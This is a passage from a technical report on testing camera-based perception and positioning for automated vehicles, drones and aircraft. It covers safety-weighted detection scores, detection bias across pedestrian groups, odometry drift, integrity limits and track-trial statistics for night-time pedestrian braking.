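Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one that developers can test on images, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This is the weakest step. A detector that finds 92 per cent of the stop signs, never finds the others and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.92. It meets the new requirement but fails the original 95 per cent requirement.

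Box overlap is also a poor measure of position. A box with the right centre but only 71 per cent of the sign's width and height still has an IoU of 0.5. If the software judges distance by the sign's apparent size, that box will make a sign 80 metres away appear to be 113 metres away. To get within 1.2 metres at that distance, the software must measure the size to about 1.5 per cent, which is a quarter of a pixel for a sign 75 cm wide seen through the camera assumed earlier. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the 0.90 figure, partly by calculating distances from the images, but does not give the calculation.

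The roughly 52,000 images came from German roads and covered 43 classes of sign. The developers removed signs that British roads do not have. They checked that the vehicle's camera had the same resolution as the camera that took the images and performed comparably. They merged rare warnings about particular wild animals into one class and discarded some of the many speed limit signs. There were too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones.

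Hawkins also asks for images of every viable combination of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. That makes up to 1,728 combinations. With 52,000 images, each class averages about 1,200, so even if half the combinations never occur, a class has only one or two images on average for each of the others.

The developers trained many candidate networks and set aside a fifth of the images in each class to compare them. Of the networks that met the requirements on these images, they chose the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. Picking the best of many networks on the same images favours one that happens to suit them, so people outside the development team assembled new images for the final check. They included extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with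 a half-hidden sign in low light, and altered existing pictures where they had no real ones.

The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. The haze level is a setting in the image-altering method, but an operator deciding whether to send vehicles out needs a visibility in metres. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and showing that would require testing people under the same conditions.

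### Ninety-five per cent of frames

The requirement of 95 per cent counts frames, but the car has to stop at signs. A car approaching at a steady 48 km/h, with a camera taking ten pictures a second, records 60 frames in the last 80 metres. All of the following detectors find the sign in 95 per cent of frames:

| Which frames the detector misses | Effect on the car |
|---|---|
| Three scattered frames in every approach | None, if the tracker bridges single gaps |
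| The first three frames of every approach | It learns of each sign at 76 m instead of 80 m |
| The last 15 frames in one approach out of five | The sign disappears 20 m before the car reaches it |
| All 60 frames in one approach out of 20 | It drives past one stop sign in 20 |

The last two cases are realistic because misses in successive frames are correlated. For example, a faded or half-covered sign stays that way for the whole approach. Assuming the car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it would run five of them with the last detector in the table.

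Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how a tracker goes wrong if it treats a detector's misses as independent. In one recording their detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black paint absorbs the lidar's light, and then detects it again. Before the gap, the tracker puts the probability that the car exists at 99.9 per cent. The three misses reduce this to 11 per cent if the tracker assumes that the detector misses 5 per cent of the time at random, but only to 87.5 per cent if it allows for misses that persist. A tracker that treats misses as independent may therefore discard a real car after the detector briefly misses it.

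How long a gap in detection can safely last depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker discards the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and happened 5 per cent of the time, the chance of 14 in a row would be less than one in 10¹⁸, so almost all the real risk comes from runs of related misses.

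*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) covers the mildest kind of miss, where the detector finds an object in every frame but one. A tracker can usually bridge such a gap. *The missing link* groups wrong frames into patterns, such as all frames with a missed object within 20 metres, so that an assessor can judge each pattern by how dangerous it is. For the stop sign, the useful results would be the share of signs that the detector found in enough frames before the car had to brake, and the longest run of missed frames in each approach. Because frames of the same sign are similar, a test with 1,200 frames of 20 signs is closer to 20 independent tests than to 1,200.

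### Giving dangerous misses more weight

Ordinary scores count a missed car on a collision course and a missed car driving away as equal errors. Several research groups have proposed scores that weight objects by the danger they pose.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which they first presented at a conference in 2020, start from the average of two ordinary measures. One is 1 minus the number of misses and false alarms divided by the number of real objects. The other is the average overlap of the matched boxes. They adjust the result for how late the system detects objects, and multiply it by a factor for the worst missed object that could lead to a collision. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. In one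 street scene the detector finds five of nine objects with no false alarms, so its precision is 100 per cent. One of the missed objects is a cyclist at risk, so the safety score is 0. (They raised the recorded speeds to create a possible collision.)

They also scored three neural networks on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and on a simulated motorway:

| Detector | KITTI, mAP | KITTI, safety score | Motorway, mAP | Motorway, safety score |
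|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN has a higher mean average precision (mAP) than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. On the motorway, RRC has the lowest mAP but the highest safety score because it found more of the vehicles that mattered. However, it found only 4 per cent of all objects there, and all three networks fall into the bottom category, "insufficient, high risk of fatality", so RRC's higher safety score is not a reason to use it on the motorway.

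Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality κ between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the object's present distance (κd), how close it will come if nothing changes course or speed (κr), and the time until then (κt). Each part is 1 − x²/Z², or 0 if that is negative, where x is the measured value and Z a limit the user chooses. They combine the parts as

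κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 20 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 3 seconds has a criticality of almost exactly 1. A car 28 metres away and moving away has a criticality of 0.13. The safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects found divided by the total criticality of all real objects. A detector that finds only one of these cars has an ordinary recall of 0.5, but its safety-weighted recall is 0.88 if it finds the first car and 0.12 if it finds the second. Because the formula uses the detector's own estimates for the objects it found, a detector that reports cars as closer than they are can raise its score and partly hide a miss.

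Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors, two of them using only cameras, on the cars in nuScenes, a large public set of driving recordings. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the real car, the detectors' ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations, although the two camera-only detectors stayed in seventh and eighth place throughout. With a tolerance of 4 metres, the ranking differed in 1,425 combinations. Because the limits can change which detector ranks first, a developer should derive them from the vehicle's speed and brakes before seeing any results.

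The most recent of these scores covers lane detection as well as objects. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, calculate criticality mainly from the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.82 at two seconds and 0.18 at three. The value is then multiplied by a severity based on accident statistics, and the worst object is counted 16 times and the next worst four times, so that many easy detections cannot outweigh one dangerous miss. In one scene, the detector misses a car that approaches from the left and hits the vehicle. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

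Gamerdinger and colleagues chose scenes that end in a crash and simulated the detectors, so their results show how the formula responds to such errors but not how often real detectors make them. They add that the ordinary and safety scores agree in most scenes. The verbal ratings are also a matter of convention. A score of 0.5 is "good" on the scale of Volk and colleagues and "bad" on the newer scale, though on both it corresponds to a low probability of minor injuries.

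Planner-based scores avoid hand-made weights by checking whether an error changes the driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes the planning KL-divergence (PKL). A neural planner predicts where the car will probably be at a series of future moments, once from the labelled objects and once from the detected ones. PKL adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

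PKL = Σ D(positions given real objects ‖ positions given detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) states that the calculation covers up to four seconds ahead and that a perfect detector scores 0. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL agreed to some extent with mean average precision, but the two metrics responded differently to dense traffic, higher speeds, bends and junctions.

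A planner-based score also reflects the planner's mistakes. The Uber software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and a score based on such a planner could rate a failure to detect one as harmless.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested whether planner-based scores predict driving better than ordinary detection scores, by comparing the scores of various detectors with how well a car drove when it used them. One planner-based score had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Scores based on mean average precision (mAP) did better, and the nuScenes detection score, a more elaborate ordinary measure, predicted driving better than plain mAP. All the experiments used the same neural planner and a fairly simple measure of driving quality, so the scores might rank differently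 with another planner.

These findings are compatible. Across many detectors in ordinary traffic, a vehicle usually drives better when its detector finds more objects. A weighted score is more useful for finding the few dangerous misses in a long recording, which a person can then examine.

### Children, darker skin and people seen from the side

An overall score can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. At night, the detectors missed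 63 per cent of the children and 38 per cent of the adults. The night figure for children is based on a small sample, with only 68 children in the larger of the two sources of night images.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so they hardly affect the overall miss rate. It was 24.3 per cent, and would have been only 26 per cent if the detectors had missed every child.

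Li and colleagues think size is the probable cause, since children have smaller boxes and the detectors mostly miss small boxes. If so, a detector that finds a 1.75-metre adult at 60 metres would find a 1.1-metre child at only about 38 metres, assuming it needs the same number of pixels for both. With the braking figures used earlier, the highest safe speed would then fall from about 92 to 71 km/h.

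A safety-weighted score can penalise a detector less for missing a child than for missing an adult. The severity formula of Gamerdinger and colleagues includes the pedestrian's age, because older people are more likely to die in a collision. If the formula takes speed in km/h, missing an eight-year-old at 50 km/h has a severity of about 0.50, and missing a 40-year-old at the same speed has a severity of about 0.64.

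The evidence on skin tone is less clear. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used American street images in which three paid workers had each labelled the skin tone of every sufficiently large pedestrian. Wilson and colleagues also labelled the test images themselves. Average precision was 4 to 10 per cent lower for people with darker skin across several networks and training settings, and neither the time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the gap. But the test images showed only 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculate that they would need about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin to confirm a gap of 0.05 in average precision.

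Li and colleagues tested their eight detectors on the 3,513 people whom the earlier team had labelled in its training images. The detectors missed 30.2 per cent of the lighter-skinned people and 29.7 per cent of the darker-skinned people, but the difference is not statistically significant. Three of the detectors missed a significantly higher share of lighter-skinned people. The two studies used different networks and different scores, and a miss rate does not account for false alarms, whereas average precision does. Their results do not establish whether detectors in general are worse at finding darker-skinned people, and neither study tested a vehicle on sale.

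A newer study looks at posture instead. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The figures below are averages at a confidence threshold of 0.25:

| Pedestrians compared | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 points higher |
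| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 points higher |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and a parked car hides the legs of someone about to step out from behind it. The differences in detection between postures remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded people shorter than 110 pixels, so small size does not explain them. An assessor who tests only with people standing upright and facing the camera will overestimate how well the detector works.

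Even if a vehicle detected all pedestrians equally well, it might not treat them equally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines the step after detection, in which a language model decides whether to give way to a pedestrian.

### Errors and gaps in the test data

Labelling errors limit how precisely a test can measure a detector. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and a requirement permits one miss in 100,000, wrong labels are 100 times as common as permitted misses, so people have to check every disagreement between detector and label. If the labeller overlooks a person behind a hedge, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm, and if the detector also overlooks her, the test records no error.

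Wilson and colleagues found boxes labelled "person" that did not contain one. When images were small, even the same annotator gave different skin-tone labels on different days, so the researchers excluded boxes smaller than 10,000 pixels. This made the labels more reliable but removed distant pedestrians from the test. Hawkins warns that labelling errors become more likely as the labelling team grows, and proposes training annotators and checking random samples of their work.

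Recorded images can also contain too few examples of rare objects and conditions. Li and colleagues could not test fog or snow because their images hardly contained any, and they had 277 rainy images against 3,800 dry ones. Merging the rare animal warnings, as in the stop-sign example, makes the classes more even, but the test then cannot show whether the detector distinguishes the individual signs. Hawkins advises against balancing the classes for verification as one would for training.

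Data from the wrong place can mislead in ways that are harder to notice. Even with the German signs removed, the stop-sign images would still lack the British signs that German roads don't have, and the example does not mention collecting any. Most British signs also stand on the left of the road, while most German signs stand on the right. Flipping the images would put the signs on the correct side but reverse their lettering.

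Li and colleagues' results suggest how much the place where images are recorded can affect detection. Four general detectors, trained to find many kinds of object, missed only 5 to 8 per cent of the large, lighter-skinned pedestrians in the American images. Four specialised pedestrian detectors missed between 43 and 61 per cent of the same people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested versions of three of these specialised detectors that had been trained on CityPersons, a set of images recorded in Germany. The difference in place is probably part of the reason for the higher miss rates, though the specialised detectors also differ from the general ones in design.

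### What an image score leaves out

Scores on recorded images do not include processing time unless the tester adds it. Two detectors can have the same mean average precision even if one takes 0.3 seconds longer per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time.

The recorded images also stay the same whatever the detector outputs. Usually a person drove the recording car and braked for pedestrians, whether or not the detector under test would have found them. In a vehicle that relies on the detector, a late detection means late braking, so the next image shows a pedestrian closer than in the recording. Recordings of careful driving contain few of the situations in which the detector's errors would matter most.

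Missing an object in the camera image may be harmless if the lidar detects it, and detecting an object early may not prevent a crash, as in Tempe. Volk and colleagues point out that their score measures only perception, and that prediction and planning are equally important for safety.

The score also does not measure how accurately the vehicle estimates its own position. A car whose estimate is off by a few metres can detect a stop sign in every frame and still stop in the wrong place.

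## Errors in camera-based position estimates

A vehicle can estimate its position from camera images through visual odometry, which adds up movement from frame to frame, or through map matching, which compares the view with mapped landmarks. Many vehicles combine the two because odometry works in unmapped areas but its error grows with distance travelled. Map matching stays accurate over distance but can identify the wrong location.

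### Drift in visual odometry

Each movement estimate that the odometer adds to its total contains a small error that no later step in the calculation removes. If the total error were 1 per cent of the distance travelled, the position estimate would be 5 metres out after 500 metres, more than the width of a motorway lane.

Random errors in successive frames partly cancel, but steady ones add up. With two cameras 20 cm apart, a 2 mm error in the assumed spacing makes every measured distance wrong by 1 per cent. A heading error of half a degree at the start shifts the estimate more than 4 metres sideways over 500 metres, even if the software measures the distance perfectly. Objects that move together can also mislead the odometer. If a car is waiting at traffic lights beside a bus that fills most of the picture, and the bus pulls forward, most of the features that the odometer follows shift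 with the bus, and the odometer can wrongly estimate that the car is rolling backwards.

### Wrong places and outdated maps

Map matching does not drift, but its errors can be sudden and large. In a warehouse with identical aisles 3 metres apart, a robot that matches its view to the neighbouring aisle gets a precise position 3 metres from the true one, and the following frames appear to confirm it. *Improving Visual Place Recognition with Sequence-Matching Receptiveness Prediction* (2025) covers systems that recognise a place by comparing the current image with stored ones, and estimates how likely the best match is to be the right one. Such an estimate allows the software to reject doubtful matches, but it has to be very good. If one match in 1,000 is wrong and the check catches 99 per cent of those, one match in 100,000 is both wrong and accepted. At one match a second, that is one about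 every 28 hours. (These rates are assumptions.)

An outdated map can cause a crash even when the car's position estimate is correct. If road workers repaint the lanes a metre to the left, a car that matches its view to the surrounding buildings still gets its position right, but it steers along the old lane. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the permitted error equally between the live position estimate and the map. To keep a car in its lane, each may be wrong by at most 0.41 metres on US freeways and 0.21 metres on local streets. Two independent random errors of 0.41 metres combine to about 0.58 metres, so the one-metre shift alone exceeds the total error allowed even on freeways.

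Combining odometry with map matching helps only if the two fail separately. Boniol and colleagues identify an undetected wrong position as the worst failure for an aircraft that taxis automatically, and allow it less than once in 10⁷ flight hours. In their example, the odometer and the landmark detector may each produce an undetected error once in 10⁴ hours, provided that no common cause affects both, because independent errors would coincide about once in 10⁸ hours. But the landmark detector uses the left camera and the odometer uses both cameras, so glare in the left lens could affect both components at once.

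### Accuracy scores

Testers compare the estimated path with a reference path from more accurate instruments. The absolute trajectory error is the root mean square of the distances between the two:

ATE = √( (1/n) · Σ |estimated position − true position|² )

Testers usually shift and rotate the whole estimated path to fit the true one before they calculate this score, which removes any constant offset. An estimate that is otherwise exact but a metre too far north along the entire route therefore scores 0, the best possible result. The relative pose error compares the estimated and true movement over short sections of the route, and drift figures such as 1 per cent come from this kind of score. Navigation engineers also quote the 95 per cent error, the value that the error stays below 95 per cent of the time.

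These scores give little information about rare large errors. For example, if the position is wrong by 5 cm in 9,990 frames and by 5 metres in another ten, the average error is 5.5 cm, the 95 per cent error is 5 cm and the root mean square error is 17 cm. If the ten bad frames are consecutive and the camera runs at ten frames a second, the car steers for one second by a position in the next lane.

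### Alert limits and protection levels

Aviation engineers encountered this problem in satellite navigation and developed the concept of integrity, meaning how far a pilot or autopilot can trust a position at a given moment. The alert limit is the largest position error that a manoeuvre can tolerate. The navigation system continually recalculates the protection level, an upper bound on the current error, from its own measurements. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, and the time to alert is the longest delay allowed before that warning.

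The vehicle cannot measure its true error while it is moving, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. With an alert limit of 0.57 metres, four things can happen:

| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.10 m | The car uses the position safely |
| 0.45 m | 0.50 m | The bound is wrong, but the car stays in its lane |
| 0.45 m | 0.70 m | The car may leave its lane without warning |
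| 0.80 m | 0.10 m | The system rejects a position that is in fact good |

A protection level that is too cautious therefore makes the system unavailable much of the time, while one that is too small is dangerous.

Engineers often use three standard deviations as the bound on position error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the error exceeds this bound in one frame in 370, or about once every 37 seconds at ten frames a second. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) instead calculates a protection level for camera-based positioning. This was a significantly more reliable bound than three standard deviations on EuRoC, a public set of drone recordings.

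### Keeping a car in its lane

The 0.57 metres comes from Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. They aim for the safety of commercial aviation, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, which is roughly a hundred times better than US roads. They assume that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, which permits 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. They allot half of these to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical parts and half to the driving software and its sensors. Positioning gets a tenth of the second half, or 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. They adopt the hourly rate this gives at 10 mph, 10⁻⁸. This is the strict end of the range, since the same per-mile limit would permit 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 85 mph.

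The alert limit depends on how much room a vehicle has in its lane. A US freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide and the widest passenger vehicle is 2.1 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. Bends reduce this to 0.72 metres because a long vehicle cuts across the curve, and allowing for an error of 1.5 degrees in the vehicle's orientation reduces it to 0.57 metres. On local streets, which are narrower and more winding, the limit is 0.29 metres. These limits assume that the car follows its intended path exactly. If it strays by 0.2 metres, the limit must be 0.2 metres smaller.

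If the errors follow a normal distribution, a risk of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 5.73 standard deviations, so staying within the 0.57-metre limit on a freeway requires a standard deviation of about 10 cm. Reid and colleagues note that real errors may not follow that distribution, and errors from matching to the wrong place certainly do not. The warning must also come quickly, because at 110 km/h a car whose heading is one degree off moves sideways about half a metre a second and uses up the 0.57 metres in just over one second.

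### Landing on a pad

For a landing, García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*, calculate limits for drones and air taxis that land on small city sites. They take the largest air taxi design they found, 15.24 metres across, and the smallest approach area they derive from European guidance, 1.5 times that width. This leaves 3.81 metres on each side. They allow the aircraft to end up outside the area once in a million landings, so the standard deviation of its total error can be at most 3.81 / 4.89 = 0.78 metres. Part of that goes to imperfect steering, for which they assume a standard deviation of about 0.26 metres. Because independent errors combine as squares, the position estimate may have

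√(0.78² − 0.26²) ≈ 0.74 m

For an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷, the horizontal alert limit is 5.33 times this, or 3.93 metres. The vertical limit is 2.98 metres because the aircraft hovers 3 metres above the pad before touchdown. The warning must come within three seconds. García Crespillo and colleagues describe these values as possible guidance that may change. The horizontal limit is 12 cm larger than the gap because it is based on a rarer event than the gap is, so an aircraft at the limit would extend slightly into the safety area around the pad.

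The same method requires proportionally larger pads for small drones. A drone 1 metre across with the same steering error needs a gap of 1.25 metres on each side to allow for that error alone, so the pad must be at least 3.5 metres wide even if the position estimate has no error.

### Run-time checks for a runway landing

Satellite receivers often pick up more satellites than they need, so they can check whether the measurements agree on one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway, using the runway's corners in place of satellites.

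A neural network marks the runway's four corners in the image and gives a standard deviation for each mark. The software uses the corners' real coordinates to find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marks. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there, divides each difference from the network's marks by the predicted standard deviation, and adds up the squares. If the network's errors are as large as it predicts, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution. If the sum is too large for that distribution, the marks do not fit the runway's shape, and the software rejects them. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and position and orientation use up six, so only two are left for the check.

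Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 images from LARD, a public set of runway approach images, and validated it on 1,261. Their three versions placed the corners with an average error of 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels for the same networks with a conventional output stage. The three versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. Their predicted standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

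After the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close, the check was tested by introducing the same error into the validation images. The sums for the altered images were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the check catches one kind of large, artificial error, but not how small an error it can catch or how often the network makes such errors. The test images were already cropped around the runway, so the test did not cover finding the runway in the full picture. Anyone who reuses the method should follow the description in the text rather than the printed pseudo-code, which compares the height of the chi-squared curve with the threshold and would reject good marks.

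The check cannot detect errors that shift all the corners together, a more basic limit that Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, lists landmarks from the wrong runway among the main threats to such systems. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network marks the corners of the wrong one, the four marks agree with each other but the position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Thys and colleagues suggest using an outside position estimate to limit where in the image the software looks for the runway.

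The 2025 check accepts or rejects a set of marks but does not calculate how wrong an accepted position could be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added that step:

protection level = g·λ + k·σ

Here σ is the ordinary uncertainty of the position, and k is the number of standard deviations that the integrity risk requires. λ is the largest disagreement the check might miss among the marks, and g is the position error that the worst possible fault causes per unit of disagreement.

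One simulation used a runway 3 km long and 50 metres wide, and image errors with a standard deviation of one pixel in each coordinate. At 2 km, the protection level along the runway was over 700 metres. From straight ahead, a small change in distance looks almost the same as a small change in the aircraft's pitch, so a fault in one corner can greatly change the estimated distance while the marked points still nearly agree. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the protection level was below 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. That calculation treats the orientation as exact, but an error of a tenth of a degree moves the line of sight by 3.5 metres at that distance.

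Using more marks also tightened the error bound along the runway, which at 1 km fell from over 400 metres with four marks to under 26 metres with 30. This assumes that faults in different marks are independent, but low sun or a wet runway could easily affect many marks at once. The calculation also needs the probability that the network misplaces a mark badly. Bruvik and colleagues had to assume this probability (one in 10,000) because learned detectors have no operating record like that of satellites. They used an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, whereas Thys and colleagues allow the on-board monitoring an integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. Using a stricter limit would make all these bounds larger.

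### When satellite positioning is lost

Satellite positioning fails in tunnels, between tall buildings and under jamming. The outage a vehicle can tolerate depends on its alert limit and on whether it can stop. The table assumes 1 per cent drift, all in the worst direction, and uses the stopping distances worked out earlier. It also assumes the carrier's limit.

| Vehicle | Alert limit | Drift reaches the limit after | Distance needed to stop |
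|---|---|---|---|
| Car, freeway, 110 km/h | 0.57 m | 57 m (1.9 s) | 82 m |
| Car, local street, 50 km/h | 0.29 m | 29 m (2.1 s) | 21 m |
| Drone with rotors, en route, 15 m/s | 10 m | 1,000 m (67 s) | 30 m |
| Warehouse carrier, 1.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 10 m (7 s) | Under 2 m |

These distances are optimistic because they use the typical drift rather than a bound on it. If a drift of 1 per cent is one standard deviation, the freeway car's protection level at 10⁻⁸ reaches 0.57 metres after 10 metres of travel.

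Losing satellite signals affects a car little, because ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to between 1 and 5 metres in the open, too imprecise to keep a car in its lane. The car relies on seeing lane markings or mapped landmarks. If it has only odometry at freeway speed, it may leave its lane before it can stop. Assessors therefore need to know how long the markings can be missing, for example under snow or at roadworks, before the car slows down.

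A drone has far more room for error en route, where García Crespillo and colleagues list horizontal limits of 10 to 14 metres for drones with rotors. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can cover a short gap in the camera estimates. But an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s², assumed here for a cheap sensor, grows to a position error of 10 metres in 20 seconds, so the drone soon needs its cameras. Over water, snow or dark ground there may be no features for the cameras to track, and the drone then cannot hold its position in the wind. For the landing, García Crespillo and colleagues propose painted markers with known coordinates. Each image of the markers gives a fresh position, so errors do not build up. The researchers also say that no standard yet exists for certifying camera navigation of this kind.

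Thys and colleagues propose a way to protect an airliner from both kinds of failure. One navigation system uses satellites and another uses cameras, and both also use inertial sensors and a barometer. The aircraft follows the satellite system until the satellite service is declared unavailable, and then switches to the camera system. A camera fault therefore cannot corrupt the position while the satellite service is available. Without a second system, the pilot would have to break off the approach when the satellite service was lost. Thys and colleagues assume that weather makes the cameras unusable in one approach out of 20.

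Warehouse robots have no satellite signal, so their assessment depends entirely on odometry, landmarks and the map. A robot that passes a landmark every 5 metres stays well within the drift distance in the table, and one that misses several in a row can stop. A farm machine that loses its satellite signal under trees can usually stop too, provided it does so before its position uncertainty is as large as its distance to the nearest ditch.

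## Trials with real objects and in poor visibility

On a test track, a detector's mistakes affect braking, and the tester can measure whether the vehicle stops in time. However, each run takes minutes, so a trial covers only a few dozen situations.

### How a track trial works

The tester chooses a target and its path, the vehicle's speed, the light and weather, the number of runs and the pass mark. In tests of pedestrian braking, the target is usually a mannequin that resembles a person on camera and radar and crosses in front of the car. Instruments record the car's speed and position, and the result is the speed at which the car hits the mannequin, if it does.

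The mannequin's timing determines how hard the test is. In trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, a car approaches at 40 km/h and, without braking, would hit the mannequin a quarter of the way across the car's front. With the braking figures used earlier, the car must start reacting about 14 metres away. If the mannequin walks at 1.4 m/s and the car is 1.8 metres wide (both assumed), the mannequin is still about 1.4 metres outside the car's path at that point. A car that waits until the way ahead is blocked will hit the mannequin, so the trial tests prediction as well as detection.

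Drone trials require the same choices, but with different values. To test whether a drone stops for a wire, a tester should hang the wire in front of trees as well as against open sky. Farm and warehouse machines have their own standard test objects.

### What repeated runs prove

A vehicle that avoids the target with probability p in each run passes n independent runs in a row with probability pⁿ. If every run succeeds, the tester can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05. The lowest pass rate that remains possible is therefore

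p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all passed | True pass rate may be as low as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| About 300,000 | 99.999% |

A car that hits the mannequin almost half the time could still pass five runs out of five. The last row corresponds to the tolerable miss rate of one in 100,000 calculated earlier. At ten minutes a run, demonstrating that rate on a track would take more than five years of testing day and night.

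Failed runs are far more informative than passed ones. A car that missed only one pedestrian in 100,000 would have about a one in 20,000 chance of failing at least one of five runs, so a single failure is strong evidence that the true miss rate is higher. Testers therefore learn most from conditions in which they expect the system to fail.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested, so fifty-nine failure-free runs with one mannequin on one dry track do not show a 95 per cent pass rate for people in other clothes or in rain.

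### Pedestrians at night and in reflective clothing

About 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but earlier IIHS research found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

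Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether street lighting or more visible clothing helps automatic braking. They drove three small SUVs from model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing from the near or the far side. The crosswalk was unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and American road authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a walking person.

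The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact, where 100 per cent means that the car stopped in time:

| Condition | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, no street lighting | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
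| Reflective strips, any lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |
| Collisions, all runs | 84% of 55 | 88% of 59 | 2% of 53 |

The Mazda slowed for a mannequin in plain black but not for the same mannequin with strips added. At 20 lux it reduced its speed by 84 per cent for black clothing and by only about 34 per cent for white. Clothing that helps a human driver see a pedestrian can make that pedestrian harder for a detector to find. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the mannequin look like separate pieces rather than a whole person, but they could not confirm this. Radar, which two of the three systems had, did not make up for the problem. The third system, the Subaru's, relies on a pair of cameras.

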